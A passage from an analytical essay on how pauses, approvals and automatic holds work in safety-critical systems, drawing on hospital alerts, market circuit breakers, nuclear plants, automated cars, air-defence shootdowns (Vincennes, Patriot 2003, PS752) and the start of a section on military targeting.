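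Clinicians in the first group dropped the order (did not re-enter it within ten minutes) after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 14% of 148 in the second group. But four patients in the first group had their treatment delayed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and the researchers ended the trial early.

The alert worked very well by the trial's own measure. If the first group had behaved like the second, they would have given up the order about 26 times instead of 111, so the alert stopped roughly 85 extra orders but also caused four known delays. That is about 21 stopped orders for each delay, but not every stopped order prevented an injury, because many patients take both drugs without bleeding. Assuming a delay does as much harm as a bleed, the alert reduces total harm only if more than about one in 21 of those orders would have caused a bleed. The trial was too small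 to show whether the proportion was that high.

A less restrictive alert might avoid the delays but lose the benefit. The same team tested one for warfarin combined with certain painkillers in *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response* (2010). Clinicians had to respond to the alert but could then continue with the order. They abandoned the order after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary alerts, which required no response.

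A delay can also turn a correct proposal into a wrong decision. For example, an agent may ask permission to replace a file, and a colleague may edit the file before anyone answers. Suppose the facts behind a case change at random, on average once every 20 minutes. In the waiting-line example, about 9% of cases would change before the reviewer finished if the mean delay were 120 seconds, and 20% if it were 300 seconds. Even a careful reviewer could approve something out of date, because her screen shows the facts as they were when the case joined the line.

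Urgent cases need a fast way past the pause, with someone reviewing its use afterwards. The four delays are a good reason to provide one, but Strom and colleagues did not compare ways of doing so, and an exception that is too easy to use would weaken the alert. To avoid acting on an outdated approval, software can check the facts again just before acting and return the case to the reviewer if anything important has changed. Many databases similarly reject a change if someone else has edited the record since the user opened it. This check is reliable for facts available to the computer, but it can't detect that a patient has got worse if nobody has entered it.

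### Workarounds

People who find a pause too slow may look for a way round it, as the signalmen did when they left the Welwyn winder's handle partly turned. In hospitals that use barcodes, nurses are supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving a dose. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 ways of getting round this process. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to carts or door frames, and others carried several patients' already scanned drugs on one cart.

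A nurse who scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the door frame creates a record of a bedside check she didn't make. Other staff may then trust that record, and this could be more dangerous than having no check at all.

Many of the workarounds had practical causes. Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes, including torn barcodes, missing wristbands, failing batteries and emergencies. Telling nurses to follow the rules would not fix a torn barcode, but a hospital can treat frequent workarounds as signs of a fault and fix the most common causes. The study supports this approach because it traced the workarounds to their causes, but it did not test how much repairs would reduce workarounds.

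Coding agents often let users turn off approval prompts so that the agent approves its own actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed. This is safer than turning off the prompts without watching, but only for actions they can stop or reverse in time.

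## Control systems faster than people: halting or holding the process

Some processes move too fast for a person to stop or reverse an action. Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts while a person reads a screen, and a damaged reactor may need cooling before its operators know which pipe broke. Requiring approval inside such a loop would only make every action late. Designers instead make the system halt, or move to a state it can hold by itself until a person has time to decide.

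### What makes a state safe to hold

A good hold gives people more time to respond, unlike a lockout on an approval screen, which makes the response take longer. In a lift, for example, springs press the brake shut and electricity keeps it open, so a power cut stops the lift. The passengers may be stuck for an hour, but they are in little danger while an engineer works out what to do.

The lift meets four conditions:

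- It can reach the safe state without help from a person, or from whatever has just failed.
- Harm builds up slowly in that state.
- The state lasts longer than people need to decide and act.
- People can restart the process without causing a new accident.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait safely. The closest it has to a holding state is steady, level flight on autopilot, which uses fuel and depends on working sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. The pilots had to take control when their information was at its worst, and they had no safe state to hold while they worked out the problem.

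A market can stop. Owners who need cash can't sell during a halt, and news keeps arriving, but everyone still owns what they owned before. (A weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it has the opposite default, because doing nothing leads to the irreversible act.)

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

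1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 they began selling them again. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
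3. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes to the end of 2:44.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The buy orders waiting in the market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic halt at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.
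6. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to recover.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery, because traders could enter, change or cancel orders while it lasted. The timing fits that explanation, since the largest seller kept selling after the halt. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while the price was rising. The halt probably helped by giving buyers time to return.

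But this was only one halt, and the price might have turned anyway. The recovery was also incomplete at first. According to FIA, a futures industry body, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, so computers must have made most of the decisions that followed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough after major news. A short halt can break a feedback loop between programs, but people need longer to reconsider what a company is worth.

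Human judgement mattered more in the second part of the crash, when the trouble spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to consider whether the price data were wrong, how much the firm might lose and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Many others withdrew from the market altogether.

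Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but customers kept sending sell orders when there were few buyers. According to CFTC and SEC staff, over 20,000 trades took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values, some as low as a penny. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. Pausing some participants in a loop can make things worse if the others continue.

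### Too many halts in August 2015

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced a pause for individual securities, "limit up-limit down". *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains that a computer sets a band around a security's recent average price. If the best price on offer reaches the edge of the band and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading stops everywhere for at least five minutes. In 2015, the band for large shares and heavily traded funds was 10% on either side of the reference price just after the market opened and 5% from 9:45.

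On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening. Trading halted 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about four each, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most of these products were funds whose own shares trade like company shares. One fund, which held shares chosen for their low volatility, halted five times between 9:30 and 10:00 and was open for less than two minutes in all. Three times it traded for only 15 seconds before halting again, about the minimum the rule allows. Nothing people did during the five-minute pauses produced a price at which the fund could keep trading.

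Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of the halts came while prices were recovering from their lows. The narrower band after 9:45 probably made this worse. Two falls of 10% take a $30 fund to $24.30, but it then needs five rises of up to 5% to return to $30, and each could trigger another pause. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the rules had been effective at stopping trading but that the exchanges had not coordinated how to restart it.

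A slower, human pause added to the confusion. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Until a share opened there, the official index used that share's closing price from the previous Friday. The index therefore fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%. A 7% fall in the index would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes. Because of the delayed openings, the index used to trigger that halt probably understated the market's fall.

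Those late openings made it hard for traders to tell what the funds' holdings were worth, but they don't seem to explain the whole episode. Nadig points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, which contains no NYSE-listed shares, suffered just as badly. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest.

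The exchanges later changed the restart as well as the trigger. An order in the Federal Register (2017) approved a new reopening process. Another amendment changed the starting reference price for securities that don't trade in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75% less frequent afterwards. A poor reference price, rather than a disorderly market, had therefore probably triggered many of the earlier pauses. In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the plan's operators saw no need to adjust the bands further, although they were working on bands for overnight trading.

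### The magnet effect

China introduced a halt for its whole stock market in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the same sequence ended trading for the day within half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

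Many people blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt and so bring it closer. Suppose a trader would lose 0.2% to worse prices if she sold slowly and 0.6% if she sold at once. If a halt comes before she finishes selling slowly, she expects to lose a further 2%. Selling at once saves her money when the chance of a halt is above (0.6 − 0.2)/2, or 20%. As the index nears its trigger, that chance rises, more traders decide to sell at once, and their selling pushes the index down further.

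A longer halt can strengthen the effect. If the next trigger would close the market for the day, and she expects that to cost her 4%, she should rush when the chance of a halt reaches 10% instead of 20%. China's second trigger was also only two percentage points beyond the first, so when trading resumed after the 15-minute pause, the market was already close to the day-long halt. In the United States, market-wide halts come at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last always ends the day's trading, as Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* explains.

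Research on the magnet effect has produced conflicting results. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes evidence of it in Korean shares, but also a study of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to reverse as they approached a limit. Most of this work concerns price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price but may let trading continue within the limit. Traders lose less by waiting at a limit than by waiting through a full halt, so a weak magnet effect near price limits doesn't rule out a strong one before a halt.

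*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that the approach to a limit tended to calm trading in Chinese shares. By its measure, however, people had brought forward 20–40% of the trades before the limit, and a larger share of the volume, because of the limit. Some traders may therefore hurry even when the overall effect is calming.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used simulated traders and found price limits and circuit breakers about equally good at preventing falls when their settings matched. But the simulated crashes came from mistaken orders, so there was no real reason to sell after the halt, while real markets often fall for reasons that a pause can't remove. The paper also cites other work in which traders rushed to sell as an index neared the level that would trigger a halt.

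This is also the main difficulty in interpreting January 2016. Bad news often makes prices fall faster as they near a trigger, so selling just before a halt doesn't prove that the halt caused it. Chinese shares lost more than 20% over the month, much of it after the regulator suspended the rule. The very fast second falls on both days are consistent with a magnet effect, but two days are too few to show how large it was.

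American market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 triggered them four times. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed these "market-wide circuit breakers", concluded that they seemed to calm the market without doing harm. However, exchanges took part in the review of their own rule, and there was no way to see how the same days would have gone without halts. Still, no second halt followed minutes after the first, as had happened in China.

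None of these automatic halts needs a person's approval, but the longer ones give people time to act. In five minutes a trader can check the news and enter a new order, and in 15 a firm can discuss how much risk it is willing to take. The manual openings on the NYSE and the firms' own decisions to resume trading in 2010 depended much more directly on human judgement, and both took longer than the computers around them could safely wait.

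### How nuclear plants give operators time

When measurements at a nuclear reactor cross certain limits, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still produces heat from radioactive decay, about 6–7% of full power at first and around 1.5% an hour later, which is 45 megawatts in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. The safe state is therefore a shut-down reactor with its cooling running.

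At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Keeping them safe after shutdown still required cooling, but the tsunami caused by the same earthquake disabled the power for most of it, and three cores melted.

Designers try to spare operators from having to act in the first minutes of a fault. In its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic protection for fast faults, typically those that need a response within 30 minutes. The American standard ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that a plant's design must allow before its safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. According to GlobalSpec, a supplier of engineering standards, these times are for design and are not meant to determine how quickly operators act in practice.

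Operators can therefore intervene sooner, which isn't always good. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Within a few more minutes, operators who had misread the state of the reactor cut the flow, and part of the core later melted. If they had left the pumps running, the damage would probably have been far smaller. A hold that removes the need to act may not stop someone from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

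Where a plant does rely on people, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance for comparing the time available with the time required. It covers cases in which operators would have to replace an automatic protection system that had failed. The calculation is a subtraction:

time margin = time available − time required

The time available comes from an analysis of how long the plant can go without the action before it breaches a safety limit. The time required runs from the first alarm to the last completed step, so it includes noticing the problem, diagnosing it, finding the procedure and carrying it out. The time available must cover all of these steps. Both estimates are uncertain, and comments on the NRC's draft asked for more help in dealing with the uncertainty. The guidance calls for closer review where the situation is complex or the margin is small, for example under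 30 minutes.

After a serious leak at a nuclear plant, emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the pumps must switch to the bottom of the reactor building, where the leaked water has collected. At one plant described in an NRC notice, some valves moved automatically, but operators still had to carry out more than ten manual actions after a low-level alarm.

The following figures are invented. The tank holds 240 cubic metres of usable water when the alarm sounds, and the pumps remove 20 cubic metres a minute, so the time available is 12 minutes. A typical crew takes two minutes to respond to the alarm and find the procedure, then performs ten actions at 30 seconds each, so the time required is seven minutes.

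| Case | Time available | Time required | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical crew | 12 min | 7 min | 5 min |
| Slowest crew in the simulator | 12 min | 9 min | 3 min |
| Slowest crew, pumps at 24 m³ a minute | 10 min | 9 min | 1 min |
| Same, with a 15-second check of each action | 10 min | 11.5 min | −1.5 min |
| Same, with the alarm set at 360 m³ | 15 min | 11.5 min | 3.5 min |

The 15-second checks might catch a wrong valve, but they add two and a half minutes to a job with one minute to spare. Raising the alarm level gives operators time for the checks. The drawback is that they then switch the pumps when less water has collected below the reactor. Automating more of the valves would shorten the job, but it would also remove some chances for a person to notice a mistake.

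Good average performance is not enough for manual actions after a fire. The NRC requires these actions to be feasible and reliable, which means crews must be able to complete them consistently, not just once under good conditions. An apparently earlier version of the same guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the steps as far as possible. These demonstrations test whether crews finish in time, unlike planted-error tests, which check whether reviewers notice mistakes. Under the NRC's review plan, a plant that replaces an automatic action with a manual one may also need a human-factors review, because the change gives operators a new task and a new deadline.

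### How much warning drivers need

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads while the driver does something else, but the driver has to take over when conditions exceed what the automation can handle. The automation can't switch off as soon as it alerts the driver, because at 130 km/h the car travels about 36 metres every second.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at four metres per second squared, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. A stationary car on a motorway is still in danger from the traffic behind, so stopping a car is much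 less safe than halting a market.

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator whose automation asked them to take over five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle in their lane. With five seconds, drivers reacted sooner but generally responded worse. They had less time to check the mirrors and tended to brake more. Drivers in both groups could physically take control in time, but the two extra seconds improved their decisions.

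Drivers take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26 seconds. Some of the slowest drivers could surely have acted sooner if necessary, but a system that started its fallback at the median time would do so before half of such drivers had taken over.

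In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combined 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) also found that people took over faster in more urgent situations. People who had been holding a phone or tablet took over more slowly. A short average takeover time in an urgent test can therefore show how quickly people react under pressure without showing that they had enough time to react well.

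In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after resuming control. A ten-second warning may be enough to get a driver's hands back on the wheel, but not to restore the quality of driving needed in an emergency. If a car can detect several minutes ahead that its automated route will end, it should warn the driver then and keep the ten-second warning for unexpected events.

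In these experiments, unlike in markets, researchers can vary the warning and compare drivers facing the same situation. The weakness is that participants know they are in a study and usually expect a request to take over from the automation at some point. A driver who hasn't had such a request for six months may respond more slowly.

### How the holds compare

| | Trigger | Length of hold | What the system holds | Measured result |
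|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | A price or index crosses a limit | Five seconds in E-mini futures in 2010, at least five minutes for single securities, 15 minutes or the rest of the day for whole markets | Trading stops and ownership stays the same | Prices recovered after the 2010 halt, but funds halted repeatedly in 2015 and China abandoned its rule within days |
| Nuclear plants | A reactor measurement crosses a safety limit | Long enough to cover the operators' first required actions, with cooling for days or longer | The chain reaction stays off while cooling continues | Timed exercises test whether crews can act in time, but they don't compare accident rates with and without a hold |
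| Automated cars | The automation nears the limit of what it can handle | Usually at least ten seconds before the fallback begins | The car keeps driving, then comes to a controlled stop | Seven seconds of warning gave better responses than five, and steering took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize |

Designers can use a hold more readily when a false alarm does little harm. An unnecessary five-second halt in a futures market does little, so an exchange can set a sensitive trigger. An unnecessary reactor shutdown can lose a day or more of electricity and puts some strain on the plant, but damaged fuel is far worse. A needless stop in a motorway lane can itself kill someone, so car makers gain more from detecting problems early, while the car can still drive safely, than from making it quicker to stop.

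## Air and missile defence: seconds to decide

An air-defence crew has no safe default while it decides, because an attacking missile keeps coming and a launch that hits an airliner can't be undone. Any pause must end before the last useful chance to fire, which can be several minutes or a few seconds away.

### The engagement time budget

An engagement normally goes through five steps:

1. **Detection:** a radar picks up an object.
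2. **Tracking:** repeated readings give its course, speed and height.
3. **Identification:** the crew compares it with flight schedules and air routes, and may warn it by radio. Equipment called "identification friend or foe" (IFF) also sends it a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code.
4. **Decision:** a person or a computer chooses whether to fire.
5. **Launch and flight:** the interceptor travels to the target, which keeps approaching in the meantime.

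The time left for a person is what remains after the other steps:

time for a person = (D − K)/v − K/u − T

- D is the distance at which the radar detects the target.
- K is the closest distance at which the crew can afford to intercept it.
- v is the target's speed.
- u is the interceptor's average speed.
- T is the time that tracking and identification take.

The following figures are invented, with an interceptor that averages 750 metres a second and targets that fly straight towards it at constant speed.

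| | Aircraft | Low-flying missile | Ballistic missile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection distance | 80 km | 24 km | 105 km |
| Closest acceptable interception | 15 km | 3 km | 15 km |
| Target speed | 200 m/s | 300 m/s | 1,500 m/s |
| Time for target to reach that distance | 325 s | 70 s | 60 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 20 s | 4 s | 20 s |
| Tracking and identification | 70 s | 30 s | 20 s |
| **Left for a person** | **235 s** | **36 s** | **20 s** |

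A ten-second pause would use 4% of the time left to decide about the aircraft, but half of the time left for the ballistic missile. If four ballistic missiles arrived together, one person would have five seconds to decide about each.

These figures also assume that the first shot hits. To leave time for a second shot, including five seconds to see whether the first worked, the crew would have to fire at the aircraft about half a minute earlier. Against the ballistic missile, it would have to fire before the radar had detected the missile.

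### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

A distracted crew that must approve each launch lets a missile through, while one that can only veto launches lets the system shoot down a misclassified airliner. In the ballistic example, a crew with a veto has 20 seconds to notice the misclassification, often with only the radar data that misled the computer.

Crews therefore make some of the decision in advance by choosing a mode. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person orders the launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system can launch by itself. A psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s writes in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that the system was among the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy", the ability to use deadly force with little direct human oversight.

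Commanders also decide beforehand whether crews may fire at targets they haven't identified. Under the American order "weapons tight", crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.

A computer's firing rule can be equally explicit, for example "launch at anything below 100 metres that approaches faster than 250 metres a second". Officers can spend an afternoon testing that rule against recorded air traffic, which they could not do during an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) recorded at least 1,775 commercial flights through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week. At that volume, a rule that wrongly matched one flight in 1,000 would target nearly two airliners a week.

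Deliberating before the battle lets people consult others and change their minds. But they have to guess what the battle will be like, and someone has to notice if they guessed wrong.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The year before, missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark. Commanders had since received revised rules stressing that they didn't have to wait to be shot at. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that fighters also used.

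The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, the captain, Will Rogers, fired on it when it was ten miles away. By official estimates, he had known about it for between three minutes 40 seconds and just under five minutes. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

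The first of two false reports that shaped the decision was an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, a sailor had left his equipment checking the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A colleague checked again and received only the type of code that civilian aircraft use, but the airliner remained labelled as an F-14.

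The second false report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, when a crewman began saying that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft climbed throughout.

Rogers had already paused. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from a fighter. The wait gave him about a minute and a half, during which the false reports of descent began. His air-defence adviser repeated them without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. At the recorded rate of climb, two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet, and the aircraft would have come about a mile closer between them.

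The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. Crist thought the last report of descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft was low enough to attack. A short check would have exposed the altitude error but would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

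People on another American ship, USS Sides, had better information about the aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew identified it as a commercial flight, but that assessment did not reach Rogers. A call between the ships might have helped more than another minute at the same screens. Rogers did get approval from the regional naval commander, but this was not an independent check, because the commander had no usable live data link and relied on what Vincennes told him.

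Waiting for the airliner to answer radio warnings also gave Rogers little information. The pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings didn't clearly identify which aircraft the ship was calling.

The radar and computers worked as designed, so most of the immediate errors were human or in communication, but the design made those errors easier to make. The large screens couldn't show altitude, and the IFF equipment didn't automatically follow the selected aircraft. The inquiry recommended training crews with simulated civilian traffic and looking at ways to correct both design problems. Crowe added that senior air-defence officers should confirm important reports, particularly ones that change their view of the situation just before firing. That would add a check of a few seconds at the point where the false altitude reports came in.

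### Patriot, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, one British and one American, killing three crew members. The system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

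Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But real missiles were so rare that these mistakes made up two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The Board's public summary doesn't state how long the crews had to decide, and its full report is classified. The time budget in the invented example suggests how a wrong label could have shortened that time. The crew there has nearly four minutes to decide about an aircraft but only 20 seconds for a ballistic missile. If the computer labels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew believes it has only 20 seconds, which leaves little time to question the label.

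Watching the track for longer might have helped, since an aircraft usually won't follow a ballistic missile's path for long. Repeating the IFF query probably wouldn't have helped, because the Board found that the system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in exercises. Other radars could have provided a more independent check, but the links between air-defence systems were weak, and a battery could be "very much alone", in the Board's words. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), a commentary by a US Army Reserve officer, also says that crews trusted the automatic classifications over conflicting human observations.

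The machine's classification and identification friend or foe (IFF) failed first, and poor communication left the crews little information to check its output against. Training further weakened the human check. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an army briefing that found 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

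The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, as well as repairs to IFF and safe return corridors for aircraft. Commanders also had time during the war to reconsider the automatic settings. Missile engagements happened about once every three days, so commanders could have checked each morning whether the mode still suited what was in the air, without delaying any launch. The risk of switching to a less automatic mode was that a large attack might come that afternoon.

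### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops, and it was on alert for retaliation.

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the shootdown to a chain of errors. Someone had failed to align the unit's radar with north after moving it, so every target appeared about 105 degrees from its true direction. The operator detected the airliner and tried to report it about 25 seconds later, but the message didn't get through. About 20 seconds after that, he fired without permission, and he fired a second missile half a minute later. Iran later corrected some of the clock times, so these intervals are approximate.

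Watching the same screen for another 45 seconds would probably have changed little, because the radar would have kept showing an aircraft coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, instead of from the southeast, where the airport was. Waiting for contact with the coordination centre might have exposed the error. The air-defence network had cleared the flight about 20 minutes earlier, and the aircraft's transponder was working normally.

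Iran had added a checkpoint that night to prevent this mistake. Airliners could start their engines only after the air-defence network had cleared them. Flight 752 waited for that clearance and got it. But *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian government's 2021 analysis, found no evidence showing whether anyone had passed the flight's details to the missile unit, so the person who most needed them may never have had them.

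The rules also forbade the operator to fire without a command, but the launcher worked without one, so the requirement depended entirely on his obedience. A lock that needed a code from headquarters would have stopped him, but an enemy could then have disabled the unit by jamming its radio.

A better time to catch the alignment error was before the flight took off. The Canadian analysis, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, says the unit had been in place for about six hours. Each earlier departure gave the crew a chance to compare an aircraft's known position with its position on the screen. The analysis also argues that the unit's commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment, since they had very likely discussed earlier flights with the operator.

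Iran says the failures were mainly human errors in aligning the radar, identifying the aircraft and firing, along with one failed message. The Canadian investigators object that this account blames only the operator and ignores his commanders. Iran also says its military has made a repeat improbable by addressing each failure, but the 2020 report doesn't describe the measures, so outsiders can't judge them.

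### When waiting costs more lives

Failing to fire can also kill people. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans (The Register, 2004). A software fault caused the failure, but a crew that pauses too long can get the same result. Patriot's record in 2003 may also have been less complete than its nine engagements suggest. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the army did not fully explain why Patriot did not engage several other Iraqi missiles.

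Suppose a longer pause had prevented both Patriot shootdowns in 2003, saving three lives. If it had also raised the chance of one hit as deadly as Dhahran by more than about 11 percentage points over the whole war, the added expected deaths would have outnumbered the lives saved. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk of pausing, because most missiles don't hit a full barracks. Near an airport, the balance is very different, because one mistaken shootdown can kill as many people as six or ten such hits.

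In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles than people can consider one by one. A crew might then approve a whole group of targets whose speed, height and origin clearly match an attack, and decide on the doubtful ones individually. That saves time, but an airliner wrongly placed in the group gets no separate check.

Automatic systems may also make fewer mistakes than frightened people. Of the three cases, Vincennes is the best evidence for this, since the computer had the right altitude and the crew reported the wrong one. But the computer couldn't identify the type of aircraft, and Crowe stressed that the navy had never claimed it could. With Patriot, the computer's classification was wrong. None of the three inquiries compares error rates with and without automatic firing, and inquiries into shootdowns leave out the occasions when a crew's hesitation saved an aircraft.

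Recent proposals mostly allow different rules for missile defence. Talbert would relax some safeguards where seconds determine survival and keep deliberate strikes slow. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in an April 2026 policy paper that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for time-critical defences. Both are policy arguments and include no measurements from current air-defence systems.

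A five-second pause would not have prevented the two airliner shootdowns. Rogers had several minutes, but he needed someone to read the altitude and call USS Sides. The Iranian operator had about 45 seconds and needed a working link to someone who knew which flights had left the airport.

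## Military target selection: where human review sits and what it can catch

An air-defence crew may have seconds to judge an approaching aircraft, but planners who want to destroy a building can usually check it days or even years beforehand, so a human pause should be much easier to fit in. But many people handle a planned target, each with different information, and the extra time helps only if someone who can find the mistake gets it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the United States struck a primary school in the town of Minab. The site had been on a list of military targets for years, and reviewers had confirmed it more than once.

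### The targeting cycle

American forces call the sequence that leads to a strike the "kill chain". The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies largely on unnamed officials, lists the people who traditionally take part: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, staff who prepare targets, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. For a "deliberate" target, which planners choose in advance, the cycle looks roughly like this:

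| Step | What people do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Analysts identify a site, describe its use and enter it in a target database | Standard |
| Nomination | Staff propose targets that suit the aims of the operation | Standard |
| Vetting | Intelligence staff check that the information behind a target is accurate | Optional |
| Civilian-harm review | Specialists map the civilians nearby and look for less dangerous ways to strike | Optional, though routine in recent years |
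| Legal review | Military lawyers examine the target list | Standard |
| Last look | Reviewers confirm the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Common practice |
| Approval | A commander decides whether to strike, and must distinguish military from civilian objects | Required |
| Strike | Crews launch the weapon | |
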